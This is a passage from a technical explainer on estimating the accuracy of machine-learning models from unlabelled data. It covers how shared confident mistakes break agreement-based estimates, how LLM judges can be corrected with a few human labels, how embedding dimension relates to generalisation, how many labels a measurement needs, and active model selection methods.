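The error falls in one case and rises in the other, even though the inputs, predictions and confidences are identical. A doctor might know which assumption is more plausible, but could not tell from the unlabelled data.

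The difficulty arises even without distribution shift. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) considers a learner that picks at random among the rules consistent with its training labels. When several rules fit, any of them could be the true one, and the learner behaves the same way whichever it is. Querying the learner on more unlabelled inputs therefore gives no information about which rule is true.

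### Shared mistakes

All three methods fail when models confidently make the same mistakes. Suppose several networks have about 90% accuracy on the source data and agree with each other 90% of the time. In the target data, 30% of the images come from a new scanner, and every network gives the same wrong answer on these with 99% confidence. The networks perform as before on the other 70%, so their true accuracy is 0.7 × 90% = 63%.

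| Method | What it measures on the target | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.7 × 10% = 7% of confidences below the threshold | 93% |
| Disagreement | Two copies disagree on 0.7 × 10% = 7% of images | 93% |
| Line | Agreement rises from 90% to 93% | about 93% |

Every estimate is 30 points too high, so the model appears to have improved. The line's built-in check does not reveal the error. If the networks' agreement ranges from 80% to 95% on the source and from 86% to 96.5% on the target, these points lie almost exactly on a line on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, but accuracy does not follow that line.

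Real shifts can also cause large errors in accuracy estimates. Garg and colleagues trained networks on some subtypes of each category and tested them on others. On a dataset of 17 kinds of living thing, the threshold method's estimates were off by 4.2 points for shifted images of familiar subtypes and 11.4 points for new subtypes. Estimates based on disagreement were off by 9.9 and 23.5 points.

Jiang and colleagues found that pretrained networks often satisfied the equality better than networks trained from scratch when the style of image changed, although they had expected copies that start from the same pretrained model to share more mistakes. The equality still failed between photographs and sketches, in both directions, and from photographs to cartoons.

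### Language models and judges

These results come mainly from classifiers with a fixed list of categories. A language model answering multiple-choice questions also chooses from a fixed list, but one writing free-form answers does not. Two correct summaries may share few words, so counting exact matches would exaggerate disagreement. The probability a model assigns to its own answer also depends on the wording, not just the content.

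An alternative to measuring agreement is to test whether a set of answers are consistent with one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a language model label a dataset and scores the labels by how well the model can predict each one from the rest. Giving every example the same label can inflate this score, so the method also checks pairs of labels for logical consistency. Labels that consistently follow a wrong rule could still pass both tests, just as models that make the same mistakes can agree on wrong answers.

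A more common approach is to have a second language model, the *judge*, mark the answers. The judge's average mark is biased if it is too lenient or shares the first model's mistakes, and a few human labels can correct this. In *prediction-powered inference*, the estimate is

$$\text{judge's average on all answers} + \text{average of (human mark} - \text{judge's mark) on labelled answers}$$

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. On 100 randomly chosen answers, it passes 84 and a person passes 76. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 8 = 74%. If the two disagree on 12 of the 100 answers, the standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.3 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on 30, it rises to about 5.4, and the human labels alone would give a more precise estimate.

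*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) tests several ways to combine a judge with human labels to estimate a smoothed profile of quality across a benchmark, not just one average. Each value in the table is the error from using labels alone divided by the method's error, so values above 1 are improvements.

| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
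| Predict quality from the judge | 3.36 | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| Predict quality from several signals | 4.19 | 2.77 | 2.38 |
| Local prediction-powered inference | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A judge helped most when labels were scarce, although the figure of 3.36 is uncertain (interval 1.83 to 6.17). The local form of prediction-powered inference did worse than using no judge. These results come from one pool of benchmark data, and a judge that works well on it may be much less reliable on other data. Human labels still mattered, because the first method's error fell by about two thirds as the number of labels rose from 50 to 200.

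### Embedding dimension

Other researchers look at a model's internal features, or *embeddings*, instead of its answers. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, relate accuracy to *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying among the embeddings. They estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. The main term of their bound on the generalisation gap is proportional to

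$$n^{-1/d}$$

for $n$ examples and a dimension of $d$. Halving this term takes 32 times as much data when $d$ is 5 and 1,024 times as much when $d$ is 10.

Models with lower-dimensional final embeddings tended to be more accurate, both among ten ImageNet classifiers (accuracies from 82.9% to 88.6%) and among twelve language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another (60.0% to 91.5%).

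Estimating the dimension requires only unlabelled inputs that the model did not train on. Computing the rest of the bound requires labels to measure the error on the examples, and other terms involve the best possible predictor, which nobody knows. Yu and colleagues also used labels to split the CIFAR images by true category before measuring the dimension. They found that its correlation with the gap depended on how many neighbours the estimate used, and choosing that number well would also require labels.

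The bound adds little for a practitioner. It applies to a fixed model and examples independent of that model. In that case, the held-out inequality already gives a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for a bounded loss, whatever the dimension.

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite relationship with another measure of dimension. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the embeddings along their main directions, the *effective dimension* is

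$$\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Among 52 ImageNet classifiers, those with a higher effective dimension in the final layer tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of weights.

Both results can be true, because points along a curve that winds through many directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a high effective dimension. A user still has to know which measure to compute and whether a high value is good. Yadav's other measure, the logarithm of the ratio between final-layer and first-layer dimension, correlated at −0.65 with accuracy for the image classifiers and at 0.69 with performance for 15 language models. Without labelled results from similar models, a user could easily get the sign of the correlation wrong. Yadav argues that the link is causal because adding noise to the embeddings lowered accuracy, but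 noise would probably do that whatever its effect on dimension.

### How many labels a measurement needs

Labels avoid all these assumptions, and a user often needs fewer than expected. To measure one model's accuracy $p$ within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the usual normal approximation requires

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

randomly chosen examples. That is 246 if the accuracy is about 80%, and 385 in the worst case, 50%. The held-out inequality, which does not rely on the approximation, requires 738. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

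Separating two models is cheaper if both answer the same examples. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in accuracy and $d$ the share of examples on which exactly one model is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence, the user needs

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

| True difference | Exactly one model is right on | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | about 310 |
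| 5 points | 20% | about 620 |
| 2 points | 4% | about 780 |
| 2 points | 10% | about 1,950 |

With a separate random sample for each model, telling 80% accuracy from 85% would take about 900 examples per model.

Most of the examples in the table do not need a label. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the example does not contribute to the difference in their accuracy. In a task with two categories, the user in the first row could run both models on 310 inputs and label only the roughly 31 on which they disagree. This method uses unlabelled data without assuming anything about calibration or the shift.

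### Choosing which examples to label

Methods for *active model selection* extend this idea to many candidates. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, introduced Model Selector, which needs only each classifier's predicted categories. It starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best, then repeats two steps:

1. Choose the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and ask an expert to label it.
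2. Multiply the probability of each model that was right by $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The constant $\epsilon$ controls how strongly one label counts. At 0.1, a single correct answer multiplies a model's odds against one that answered wrongly by nine, which Okanovic and colleagues found too large a shift. At 0.4 the factor is 1.5, so a similar shift takes five or six such examples. The method chooses $\epsilon$ without labels, through trial runs of the selection that use the models' most common predictions in place of the true answers.

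Across 18 collections totalling more than 1,500 models, Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model. To find a model within 1% of the best model's accuracy, it needed up to 72% fewer labels, but 6 to 24% more on three collections.

CODA, the later method by Kay and colleagues, had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of 26 tasks. But its reliance on consensus can lead it to choose a poor model. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its regret was six times that of random sampling. The categories were unbalanced, CODA underestimated the imbalance, and it chose a model that gave the same answer for every sentence.

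For free-form answers, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, replace agreement with a similarity score $s$ between texts. Their method, Select-LLM, picks the query $q$ with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{j,k} P_j\,P_k\; s\big(f_j(q), f_k(q)\big)$$

where $P_j$ is the current probability that model $j$ is the best and $f_j(q)$ is its answer. It therefore asks for a reference answer where the leading candidates differ most. On 23 datasets with 156 models, it found the best model with 15 to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. The smallest saving was on Russian-to-English translation and the largest on news summaries.

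Durmazkeser and colleagues scored each answer against a trusted reference. They did not test labels from human preferences or judge models, which are noisier. Select-LLM also needs every candidate's answer to every query before it can pick the first query to label, so it saves labels but not computation. For agents whose test runs cost thousands of dollars, generating those answers could cost more than the labels it saves.
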